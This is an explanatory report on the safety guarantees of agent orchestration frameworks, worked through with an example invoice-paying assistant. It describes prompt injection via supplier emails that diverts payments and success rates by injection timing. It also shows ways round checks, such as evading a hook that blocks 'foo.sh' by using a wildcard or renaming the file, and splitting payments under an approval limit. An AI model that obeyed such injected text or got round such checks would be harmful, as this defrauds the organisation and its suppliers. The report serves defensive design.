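# Agent orchestration frameworks: what they guarantee about safety and what they do not

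## What an orchestration framework does

An agent orchestration framework is software that sends context to AI models, executes their tool calls, stores state and determines which step comes next. Developers use one to turn a language model, which only produces text, into a system that can carry out a task such as fixing a bug or processing an invoice. LangChain, one of the earliest, appeared in 2022. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each maintained its own framework.

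A language model cannot open an inbox or move money on its own. It can write text that names a function and gives its arguments, and the framework is the program that reads this text and can run the function. Organisations deploy the framework as part of a *composed system*, which also includes the models, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the people who approve actions. Whether a payment reaches the right account depends on all of these parts.

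### The invoice assistant

Consider a company whose suppliers send their invoices by email. It builds an assistant and gives it five tools:

- read inbox
- look up order, which searches the company's purchase orders
- edit supplier record, which can change a supplier's address, contact person or bank account
- schedule payment
- send email, to colleagues or to anyone outside

The assistant also keeps free-text notes on suppliers ("rounds freight up; usually corrects it when asked"), and the framework shows it the relevant note when a supplier next writes. The assistant's users are the accounts clerks, who give it work and answer its questions, and a finance manager, who approves some payments. Suppliers are not users, but their messages reach the model every day, as do messages from anyone else who knows the inbox address.

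### One turn of the agent loop

A clerk types "Process this morning's invoices." Developers call a model that works through such a request in a loop an *agent*. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The framework assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive for this call. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the clerk's request, the history of the run so far and any supplier notes the framework has fetched.
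2. The framework sends the context to the model and gets text back.
3. It parses that text. If the model is asking to act, the text contains a *tool call*: a structured request that the framework run a named function with given arguments, such as "look up order" with the number 4471.
4. It checks the call. Do the arguments have the right types? May this agent use this tool? Must a person approve first?
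5. It runs the function. Ordinary code queries the order database, with credentials that the developer supplied and that the model need never see.
6. It appends the call and its result to the context.
7. It calls the model again with the longer context, or stops if the last output was a final answer with no tool call in it.

OpenAI's *Running agents*, a developer guide, gives much the same cycle in five steps and describes the rest of the company's kit as built on it. A run normally ends when the model stops calling tools. Because that depends on the model, the framework also needs a stopping rule of its own. In the guide's Python edition, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error, and a tool call in malformed JSON (the text format models usually use for tool calls) also raises an error.

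The developer largely decides what happens at step 4. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework in which optional functions called hooks run before and after each tool call. A hook that runs before the call can approve, reject or modify it, and the first rejection stops it. A hook that runs afterwards can shorten or summarise the result before the model reads it. One built-in hook searches commands for dangerous patterns, and another sends the command to a second language model for a verdict. Both are *guardrails*, checks on inputs, outputs or tool calls that can block or flag them, but they fail in very different ways. Roman and Roman also call runs of their framework deterministic because its code executes in a fixed order. That can be true of the code, but the model may still write different text on two passes over the same inbox.

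### Why early text has late effects

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, put the loop into a few symbols. Slightly simplified, let $c_{k-1}$ be the context before step $k$. The model picks an action $a_k$ with a probability that depends on that context, $\pi(a_k \mid c_{k-1})$. The tool returns a result $y_k$. Then

$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (a_k, y_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". Unfold the formula and the context at step $k$ is the starting context plus every action and every result since. If $y_1$ is a supplier's email, that email is among the inputs when the model picks a bank account at step 9.

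The formula does not give the clerk's words more weight than the supplier's. Frameworks mark which text came from whom, and developers train models to favour instructions from users over instructions in documents, but that preference is only a learned tendency. A *prompt injection* occurs when a model follows text from an outside source as if its user or developer had given the instruction.

Wen and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They used AgentDojo, a test suite that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and other data an agent reads, with no defence switched on. In tasks of four tool calls, an instruction that first appeared in the first result succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and zero in the fourth. This decline is consistent with the formula, but its size is less certain. Some of the groups may be small,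 since 15.38% equals two successes in 13 attempts and 5.88% equals one in 17. In tasks of three calls, the first two rounds differed by only about five points. The zero is almost automatic, because the planted text has no later call to influence after the last one.

Developers can shorten the context, but this can remove instructions the model still needs. An example in OpenAI's guide keeps only the standing instructions and the last five items of the conversation. After a few tool calls, a clerk's "don't pay Harlow Paper until I've checked" would be gone. Deleting a hostile email from the context also does not undo an action the model has already taken because of it. The standing instructions can themselves become outdated. According to Anthropic's *claude-agent-sdk 0.2.188* (2026), the package page of its Claude Agent SDK, the software by default records the system prompt on a session's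 first request and reuses it afterwards, even when someone resumes the session later. If a developer then adds a rule to a custom prompt, the rule takes effect only when the software compacts the session's history or a new session starts.

### What developers add to the loop

Each tool gives the composed system a capability, such as reading private files or sending email to outside addresses. Combinations of tools create further capabilities. An assistant that can read the inbox and send email can also forward the inbox, even if nobody intended it to.

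*Memory* is information that the framework keeps outside the model and puts back into the context later, in the same task or a different one. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a run's state that lets the run resume after a crash or a pause. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, "checkpointers" save the state of one thread of work, and "stores" hold facts that many threads share. The supplier notes would go in a store. The formula affects later runs through these notes, because a note the assistant writes on Monday is part of the starting context on Thursday.

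In a *workflow*, the developer fixes the sequence or graph of steps in code, and models carry out some of the steps but can't freely choose the route. An invoice workflow might read an email, have a model extract the supplier, amount and order number, look up the order, compare the amounts in plain code, and only then pay the invoice. The model can't skip the comparison, though it may misread the amount being compared.

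A *subagent* is a model run that another model run starts to do part of its task, such as reading one long contract and reporting back a delivery date. A *handoff* passes the whole conversation to a different agent, which continues it. By default, the OpenAI SDK gives the receiving agent the raw transcript, so if an inbox agent hands off to a payments agent, the payments agent also receives the supplier's email unless the developer adds a filter.

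Routing between models means that code picks which model answers each call, usually to save money or time. Roman and Roman's framework includes a router that chooses the cheapest provider the user has configured an access key for. Two offices could therefore install the same code and run different models, with different error rates.

Two open protocols connect these systems to outside tools and agents. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI applications find and call tools that separate servers offer. The company could connect its accounting system through an MCP server instead of writing its own tool. MCP standardises how applications request a tool but leaves much of the control over who may use it to the server and the application. The *Agent2Agent* protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers send each other tasks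 without exposing their internal tools or memory. A supplier's billing agent could use it to ask the invoice assistant about a late payment, and that message would be outside text, as an email is.

### How the main frameworks differ

Most frameworks now let either a model or a developer choose the next step, though a few years ago they could be sorted by which of the two did so. LangChain presents LangGraph as a low-level tool in which developers define a graph that mixes fixed steps with model-driven ones. LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) recommends it for advanced needs and the company's main LangChain package, which runs on top of LangGraph, for a ready-made agent. Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, offers both agents and graph-based workflows. Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead if one can handle the task. Version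 1.0 of the framework became generally available on April 3, 2026, according to Microsoft.

Version 2 of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) likewise pairs agents with a graph engine (Google, 2026). CrewAI combines "crews", teams of agents with assigned roles, with "flows", which have conditional branches in code. OpenAI's framework (2026) stays closer to the plain loop, with handoffs between agents and agents that other agents can call as tools. Anthropic's SDK wraps the loop of its coding agent, Claude Code.

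| Framework and version | Maker | Who chooses the next step | What state it saves | Built-in checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.24 | LangChain | The developer's graph; a model where a step allows it | Checkpoints for each thread; stores across threads | Pauses in which a person can inspect or edit the state |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.26.0 | OpenAI | The model, including handoffs to other agents | Conversation history, in the application's storage or on OpenAI's servers; paused runs | Guardrails on input and output; approval of tool calls; turn limit |
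| Microsoft Agent Framework (1.0 in April 2026) | Microsoft | The model in an agent; the graph in a workflow | Agent sessions; workflow checkpoints | Middleware that intercepts actions; typed routing; human review |
| Claude Agent SDK 0.2.188 | Anthropic | The model | Sessions that can resume | Permission rules; hooks that can deny a tool call |
| Google ADK 2.15.1 | Google | The model in an agent; the graph in a workflow | Workflow state | Confirmation before a tool runs |
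| CrewAI 1.15.41 | CrewAI | Agents in a crew; code in a flow | Memory; optional automatic checkpoints | Guardrails; hooks that can abort a flow; human feedback |

CrewAI's version number comes from Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026). CrewAI added automatic checkpoints, and SQLite storage for them, in release 1.14.0. The aborting hooks, which CrewAI calls boundary hooks, are listed in its changelog.

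An entry in the last column means that a mechanism exists, but the developer still has to switch it on and configure it correctly. The names of settings can also mislead. For example, the `allowed_tools` option in the Claude Agent SDK approves the listed tools in advance but does not limit the model to them. If the developer of the invoice assistant listed its five tools there, the model would still have access to the full Claude Code toolset, which includes editing files and running shell commands. When the model requests an unlisted tool, the other permission settings determine whether it can run. Anthropic explains that the developer must name a tool in `disallowed_tools` to block it.

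Framework makers say openly where their responsibility ends. Microsoft tells developers that they are responsible for content filters, other safety systems and testing each application. The software also changes quickly. Anthropic published twelve versions of its Python package between November 3 and November 23, 2026, and still labels it "alpha".

### What developers report going wrong

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive study of defects in this layer in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*. They collected every public issue that users filed on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2023 and March 2026 for five frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. From 15,822 issues, they kept 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests. Five experienced engineers labelled each bug by cause and symptom. To compare agent frameworks with deep-learning frameworks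 such as PyTorch, which programmers use to build neural networks, the researchers drew a sample of 1,000 reports, 250 from each agent framework except MetaGPT.

In that sample, 76% of the bugs caused wrong or missing behaviour and only 5.5% caused crashes, whereas an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks put crashes at 51.4%. For the invoice assistant, a crash is often the better outcome, because no payment goes out. An order lookup that returns nothing when it should return an error is worse, because the model treats the result as "no matching order" and continues. Zhu and colleagues describe such bugs as silent failures. That is probably right for many of the reports, but their category covers any mismatch between expected and actual behaviour, and some of those mismatches must have been easy to notice.

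Most of the causes lie where components connect. Misconfiguration accounted for 18.9% of the sample, misuse of the framework's programming interface for 13.6%, and changes to that interface that broke existing code for 12%. Another 10.6% came from errors in saving and reloading structured data, and 9.4% from model output that the framework could not parse. The first two categories include mistakes in users' own code and settings. These mistakes still matter to a reviewer, who has to judge the whole system, even if the framework worked as documented.

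These shares describe reports, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates. Someone has to notice a bug before reporting it, so quiet failures may well be undercounted. The study also provides little evidence about attacks, because it excluded security advisories that came without an observed faulty run. It did not cover the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kits. Of the feature requests, 3.09% were mainly motivated by reliability or security, while 18.54% sought more flexible ways to arrange agents and tasks.

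### Enforced properties and measured rates

People who call an agent "safe" often confuse two kinds of claim. An *enforced property* holds whatever the model outputs, as long as stated assumptions about the code and configuration are true. A *measured rate* is how often something happened in tests, and it applies only under similar conditions. An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include both kinds of claim, but it must support enforced properties with an inspection of the code and its assumptions, and measured rates with test records.

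An example of an enforced property is a rule in the code behind "schedule payment" that refuses any payment above £5,000 unless the finance manager has approved it. With that rule in place, neither a deceptive email nor a model error can make that function schedule an unapproved payment of £6,000. This protection depends on the function being the only route to the bank, the model being unable to write the approval itself, and the limit being unchanged. The function is not the only route if the developer has left shell commands switched on and the bank credentials are in a file on the same machine.

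The wording of the property matters just as much, since two payments of £4,000 satisfy the rule. The example hook on Anthropic's package page has the same gap. It denies any shell command that contains the text "foo.sh", but the file foo.sh can still run, because a command can refer to it by a wildcard or copy it under another name first.

Suppose the developer sends the assistant 200 test emails, each with a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank account, and the assistant obeys three. The measured rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3% from sampling error alone. If the true rate is 1.5% and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 such emails has about a 78% chance that at least one works. A real attacker would also change the wording after each failure, which the test did not do. The developer has to run the test again whenever the company,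 or a router acting on its behalf, switches to a new model.

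## Stating what must never happen and checking combinations of tools

The £5,000 approval rule lets two payments of £4,000 through because it limits one function, while the company is worried about money reaching the wrong account. Developers can avoid many such gaps by writing down the outcomes they cannot accept before they write any rules. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to do this with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that safety engineers already apply to aircraft and self-driving cars.

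The analyst starts with a list of *losses*, the outcomes nobody will accept, and then looks for the *hazards* behind each one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. The company can't stop a fraudster from writing to it, but it can control which bank accounts its payment queue contains. Inverting a hazard gives a *constraint*, which names the state the system must stay out of. For the invoice assistant, the list might begin like this:

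| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays someone it does not owe | The queue holds a payment to an account other than the supplier's current one | Every payment goes to the current account that the supplier has confirmed |
| The company pays a debt twice | The queue holds two payments for one invoice | Each invoice has at most one payment |
| A supplier learns what its rivals charge | An outgoing email contains another supplier's prices | Emails to a supplier contain only that supplier's data |
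| A supplier stops delivering | An approved invoice is overdue and no clerk knows | Every approved invoice gets a payment or a clerk's attention before its due date |

The last row is easy to forget. An assistant that refused every payment would satisfy the other three.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) identify losses by listing the people an agent affects and what each of them values. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues about the new time also reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as its developer intended.

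From this loss they derive a rule that code can check: no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after each change, so that colleagues know about it. Comparing the two rules reveals a conflict. The most cautious way they suggest to enforce the privacy rule is to block email once the agent has listed events, but then an agent that listed events to find the clash could not notify the attendees.

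Doshi and colleagues checked a model of their design in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. This result holds only for the tools in the model and sequences within the length limit, and only if private data is labeled correctly. The team had planned but not yet built the engine that would enforce the rules on real tool calls.

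Published lists of risks can help an analyst who has run out of ideas. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote in 2026, groups the risks of agents under five headings:

- *Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder who compromises a minor tool then uses that access to alter contracts and approve payments.
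- *Design and configuration risks* come from insecure set-up. For example, a system may check a permission once at start-up and rely on the answer long after it should have changed.
- *Behaviour risks* cover unexpected actions, whatever their cause. An agent that installs software updates might also delete the firewall logs because a user slipped that into the request.
- *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, including errors that spread from one agent to the next.
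- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can reconstruct which agent or design choice caused a wrong payment.

These groups overlap. In the procurement scenario, the agent has too much access, other agents trust it without checking, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The headings are therefore more useful for finding hazards than for classifying them. The agencies consider analysing components one at a time inadequate, and they recommend STPA.

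### One unsafe payment, step by step

STPA has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*). The table of losses and hazards above completes the first step for the invoice assistant.

In a control structure, a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each action using a *process model*, its current picture of the process. An introduction to STPA by Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that lands on legs. The legs vibrate as they deploy, which triggers a touchdown signal, and the computer disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. That command would have been correct on the ground, but the computer's process model is wrong, so the craft crashes.

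In the invoice assistant, the model and the framework together form the controller, and the payment queue is the process. The control action is a call to "schedule payment", the context is the process model, and the feedback includes purchase orders and supplier records. The assistant can edit supplier records, so it can change the feedback it later relies on, a weakness that this mapping makes visible. The finance manager is also a controller, whose understanding of a payment comes from an approval screen.

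The analyst then considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The action is missing. The assistant never schedules a payment that is due.
- The action itself causes a hazard. The assistant schedules a payment to the wrong account.
- The timing or order is wrong. The assistant schedules a payment before a clerk has settled a dispute over the invoice.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended.

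Suppose the assistant schedules a payment for Harlow Paper to the wrong account. To find loss scenarios, the analyst asks how that could happen:

- A fraudster posing as Harlow emails new bank details, and the assistant puts them on the supplier record.
- Harlow really does change its bank, and the model misreads a digit.
- The supplier search returns Harlow Packaging instead of Harlow Paper.
- A run resumes from last week's checkpoint, with Harlow's old account still in the context.
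- The finance manager approves the payment because the screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but does not mention that the account changed yesterday.

A rule that allows payments only to confirmed accounts would stop the fraudster and the misread digit, provided a clerk confirms new details by phoning a number the company already holds. It would not stop the mix-up of names or the old account, because someone had confirmed those accounts. A stronger design would not let the model choose the account. The "Schedule payment" tool would accept an order number but no account number. Ordinary code would then look up the supplier on that order and the supplier's current confirmed account, and the assistant could not mark an account as confirmed. The model could still pick the wrong order, so that hazard needs a separate check.

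The method takes a lot of work, and the analyst may still miss scenarios. Some teams now have language models do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards in it. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, or the tool could email a report that still contains unresolved errors.

### Four properties of a secure action

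The same tool call can be correct in one run and a security breach in another. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, propose four properties that an action must have in its context. The invoice assistant could violate each of them:

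- *Task alignment* means that the user's objective is a permitted one and that the run as a whole still pursues it. The assistant violates this if a clerk asks it to process invoices and it starts negotiating discounts with suppliers.
- *Action alignment* means that each individual action serves the objective. The assistant violates this if, partway through the morning's invoices, it changes the address of a supplier that sent none of them.
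- *Source authorization* means that the instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources. The assistant violates this if it deletes a supplier's bank details because an email from a stranger told it to.
- *Data isolation* means that information flows only where permissions allow. The assistant violates this if it quotes one supplier's prices in an email to another.

To check these properties perfectly, a developer would need to know which inputs acted as instructions for a given action, where those inputs came from, and whether the action served the user's objective. Siu and colleagues define five functions that would supply this information, which they call oracles because real systems can only approximate them. Nobody can yet reliably trace a model's action back to the sentence that caused it. For now, developers can use the properties to state requirements, but most of the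 properties need another mechanism to enforce them.

Their combined definition also has a logical flaw. Let $T$ stand for task alignment, $H$ for "the action serves the user's objective", $A$ for "every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source", and $D$ for data isolation. Their condition for a secure action then simplifies to

$$T \land H \land (A \lor H) \land D$$

The paper includes the "or $H$" so that a user can tell an agent to follow a recipe from a website. But $H$ is already required on its own, and the bracket is true whenever $H$ is, so source authorization adds nothing. This contradicts one of the paper's own examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. The paper calls this a violation of source authorization, but the formula allows it because the purchase serves the user's objective.

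A fraudulent change of bank details follows the same pattern. The clerk asked for Harlow's invoice to be paid, but a stranger chose the account that receives the money. Developers can prevent this by specifying where each argument of a tool call may come from. For example, the invoice amount may come from an email, but the account must come from the table of confirmed accounts.

Siu and colleagues derived their four properties by sorting the attacks described in 87 papers, and they acknowledge that the properties can miss harmful combinations of actions. In their example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the whole repository public. Each action can serve the user's objective, but together they expose the file.

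### When two safe parts are unsafe together

Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and describes harm from combinations of authorised actions as characteristic of agents. Chu argues that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Spera (2026) presents a way to compute what a set of tools can do in combination in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

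The developer writes down a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule $(S, T)$ means that a system with all the capabilities in $S$ also has those in $T$. The resulting structure is a *directed hypergraph*. It differs from an ordinary graph in that one link can have several starting points, all of which must be present. The *closure* of a starting set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains everything the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly:

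$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup\{T : (S,T) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\}$$

The process ends when a pass adds nothing new. The developer also names a set $F$ of forbidden capabilities, and $A$ is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's algorithm computes the closure without rereading the whole rule list on each pass:

1. Give every rule a counter equal to its number of prerequisites.
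2. Put the starting capabilities on a to-do list.
3. Take a capability off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the list, leaving out any the system already has.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

Each capability enters the list at most once. With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ prerequisites per rule, the running time is proportional to $n + mk$, which is negligible for a system with a few dozen tools.

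The proof that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole needs only three capabilities. Call them $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, let $f$ be forbidden, and let the only rule be $(\{u_1, u_2\}, \{f\})$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

An agent with only $u_1$ is safe, and so is an agent with only $u_2$, but a system with both can reach $f$. This requires the rule to have at least two prerequisites. If every rule had just one, the combined system could reach only what at least one of its parts could already reach alone.

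### A closure for the invoice assistant

The assistant starts with five capabilities, one for each of its tools. Suppose the developer writes four rules and forbids two results, "diverted payment" and "leaked correspondence".

| Rule | Prerequisites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Read inbox | Follow a stranger's request |
| R2 | Follow a stranger's request; edit supplier record | Put a stranger's account on a supplier record |
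| R3 | Put a stranger's account on a supplier record; schedule payment | Diverted payment |
| R4 | Read inbox; send email | Leaked correspondence |

R1 and R4 apply on the first pass, which adds "follow a stranger's request" and "leaked correspondence". The second pass adds "put a stranger's account on a supplier record" through R2, and the third adds "diverted payment" through R3. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the closure has nine members, including both forbidden results.

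If "edit supplier record" is removed and clerks make those changes by hand, R1 and R4 still apply, but R2 lacks one prerequisite and never applies, so R3 lacks one too. The closure shrinks to six members: the four remaining tools, "follow a stranger's request" and "leaked correspondence". The diverted payment is no longer reachable, but preventing the leak takes a separate change, such as replacing "send email" with a tool that can write only to colleagues.

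It helps to find the smallest combinations of tools that can produce a forbidden result, which here are {read inbox, edit supplier record, schedule payment} and {read inbox, send email}. Any system whose tools include either combination is unsafe under these rules, however the developer divides the tools among agents. Suppose an inbox agent can read email and edit supplier records, and a payments agent can only schedule payments. Neither can divert a payment alone, but together they can, even if they never exchange a message, because the payments agent uses the records that the inbox agent edits.

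The algorithm finds every consequence of the rules it receives, but it can't find rules the developer failed to write, and the four above are incomplete. If "schedule payment" accepts an account number from the model, an agent can divert money just by following a stranger's request and scheduling a payment. Removing "edit supplier record" wouldn't prevent this, yet the computed closure would still show no problem. "Look up order" appears in no rule, which should make a reviewer suspicious, because together with "send email" it could disclose the company's prices.

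### How much the theorem establishes

Spera grants that the phenomenon was known. Logicians had seen it in systems of if-then clauses, and security researchers had studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. In an older parallel, McCullough showed in 1988 that two systems can each have *non-interference* but lose it when connected. Non-interference means that privileged users' actions don't affect what unprivileged users can observe. Spera contributes a simple way to apply the idea to agents' tools.

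Some of the paper's further results are wrong, and the three-capability example refutes two of them. Adding $u_2$ to an empty system brings one new capability, but adding it to a system that already has $u_1$ brings two, $u_2$ and $f$. This contradicts Spera's claim that gaining capabilities has diminishing returns, and a performance guarantee for choosing capabilities greedily fails too because it depends on that claim. A lemma behind Spera's "Safe Audit Surface" theorem is also false. It implies that any safe addition must supply the last missing prerequisite of some rule, but adding $u_1$ to an empty system is safe and the rule still lacks $u_2$. A developer can efficiently check whether a given set of tools is a smallest unsafe combination by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. Spera wrongly claims that this check is computationally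 hard. Listing all such combinations can be slow, since there may be very many. The closure algorithm and the main theorem do not depend on any of these claims.

Spera also concludes too much from the main theorem, which shows that components validated separately can be unsafe together. Spera argues that an architecture that validates components separately therefore has no formal guarantee of safety as a whole, but some checks on single components do carry over to the whole. If no agent in the company can edit bank details, then no combination of those agents can either, unless some rule creates that ability. Forbidding every agent from having one ability in each dangerous combination is therefore a sound strategy, though a restrictive one.

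The closure also ignores amounts, order and approvals. A capability is either present or absent, and once present it stays. The closure treats a payment function that requires a manager's approval above £5,000 the same as one with no limit, unless the developer defines "schedule a large payment without approval" as a separate capability. The method can therefore flag a system as unsafe even when controls inside its tools would prevent the harm.

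As evidence that the problem is common, Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step with several joint prerequisites. The tasks came from two public test collections, and an automatic rule identified many of the dependencies. The figure supports using hypergraphs to describe tools, but it does not measure how many of those combinations were dangerous.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

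Many practitioners use a shorter test from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the data out. The invoice assistant has all three, since it sees the company's orders, reads strangers' emails and can write to anyone.

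Willison describes data theft, but an attacker can divert a payment without stealing any data. If the developer removes "send email", the assistant no longer has the obvious way to send data out, but it can still put a fraudster's account on a supplier record and pay it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. Scheduling a payment changes state, so the invoice assistant has all three. Meta advises supervising such an agent, for example by having a person approve its actions. It presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

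The rule applies only "within a session", which leaves a gap. Suppose a morning session reads supplier emails and writes notes, with no access to orders or payments. An afternoon session reads the notes and schedules payments, but has no access to the emails. Each session has two of the three properties. A fraudster's email can still lead the morning session to write "Harlow Paper has moved to a new account", and the afternoon session may act on it. The rule prevents this only if the developer recognises that the notes are untrustworthy input.

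Meta's diagram also labels any combination of two properties "Safe". At best, that is true only of the prompt injection attacks the rule addresses. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment had private data and a means of sending email, but received no untrusted input. Both tests amount to a single ready-made rule with three prerequisites. They take a minute to apply and will catch many bad designs, but a developer still has to write the rules specific to paying suppliers.

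### How often safe add-ons form risky pairs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how common such combinations are, using a framework they called SkillReact. They studied *skills*, packages of instructions and sometimes code that users add to an agent. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and scanned each for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or handling credentials. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, which together make data theft possible.

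Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 were individually safe by this standard. They form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%) the two skills together matched at least one forbidden combination.

Most of these flags were false alarms. The scanner searched for telltale words and code, and could misread a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill handles credentials. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 200 cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. Each case was a pair of skills and one combination that the pair matched. Two language models judged every case, and a human auditor then reviewed their verdicts. After weighting by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

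The 18.2% is a share of flagged cases, and one pair can account for several of them. The researchers estimate that about 4% of all individually safe pairs pose a real risk, but that estimate depends on an assumption about how the cases overlap. The 18.2% is also based on few observations. Reading files plus network access made up 42.7% of the flagged cases, but the auditor sampled only 20 of these and judged two to be real. Judging one more to be real would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The true uncertainty is wider than the interval because there was only one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding.

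Checking only pairs of skills can also miss risks. In the invoice example, diverting a payment takes three tools, and if each came in a separate skill, every pair would pass. Wang and colleagues propose an install-time check that avoids this by examining the combined capabilities of everything the user has installed. It took less than a millisecond per installation on their data, but it covers only their ten combinations and relies on the same error-prone scanner.

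A model given a risky pair of skills will not necessarily use them harmfully. In one experiment, researchers gave models pairs of skills that made it possible to download and run a program, and openly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one.

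They then kept the request fixed and varied the skills, running each of six models from other developers three times per setup. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. The installed skills determine what an agent can do, while the model's disposition affects whether it does it. Removing a tool from the invoice assistant therefore protects the company whichever model is running, whereas a model's refusals are known only as a rate measured in tests.

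The control recorded only whether the models agreed in text, because they had no tools to run, and it did not include the Claude models. Eighteen runs per condition are also too few to explain why compliance was highest without skills. The request came openly from the user, whereas the main risk for the invoice assistant is instructions hidden in a supplier's email. In an earlier set of 27 trials with injected instructions, none of the three Claude models tested attempted the forbidden action, but those trials used abstract descriptions of skills and covered only three of the ten forbidden combinations.

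## Choosing a workflow, one agent or several agents

Once a developer has chosen which tools the invoice assistant may use, code, one model, or several models that send each other messages must determine when each tool runs. Microsoft describes a spectrum from applications in which the model determines everything to applications in which code does, and different parts of one system can fall at different points on it.

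### A graph that puts matching before payment

As a fixed graph, the assistant might look like this:

```
read email -> extract fields -> look up order -> compare --(match)-----> schedule payment

|

+------(no match)--> ask a clerk
```

Each name is a *node*, a step the framework runs, and each arrow is an *edge*, which determines what can run next. A model extracts the fields, and ordinary code does everything else. In Microsoft's framework, developers can attach a condition to an edge, so "schedule payment" would run only when the comparison returns a match.

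In graph theory, a node $M$ *dominates* a node $P$ if every path from the start of the graph to $P$ goes through $M$. To check this, a reviewer deletes $M$ and looks for any remaining path from the start to $P$. In the drawing, deleting "compare" leaves no path to "schedule payment", so the graph cannot reach a payment without a comparison, whatever the model writes. The reviewer has to repeat the check after every edit. For example, adding a shortcut for urgent invoices from "look up order" to "schedule payment" would let those payments skip the comparison.

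The match can still be wrong because the model misread the amount or because the invoice duplicates one the company has already paid. The guarantee covers the order of the steps, but the data can change between them. If a model restates the amount after the comparison, the system may pay a different amount from the one it compared. The payment node should therefore take a reference to the record that passed the comparison, and no model should be able to edit that record.

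It also matters what the framework lets a node do and when the node runs. Strands Agents' *Lesson 11*, a tutorial for a framework from Amazon Web Services, describes graphs in which each node is a full agent. If the agent in "read email" also has the payment tool, it can pay before the comparison runs. According to the tutorial, a node runs when all its incoming edges are satisfied. If the developer adds the finance manager's approval as a second edge into "schedule payment", a payment therefore needs both a match and an approval. In a framework that ran a node when any one incoming edge was satisfied, the same graph would allow a payment with only one of them.

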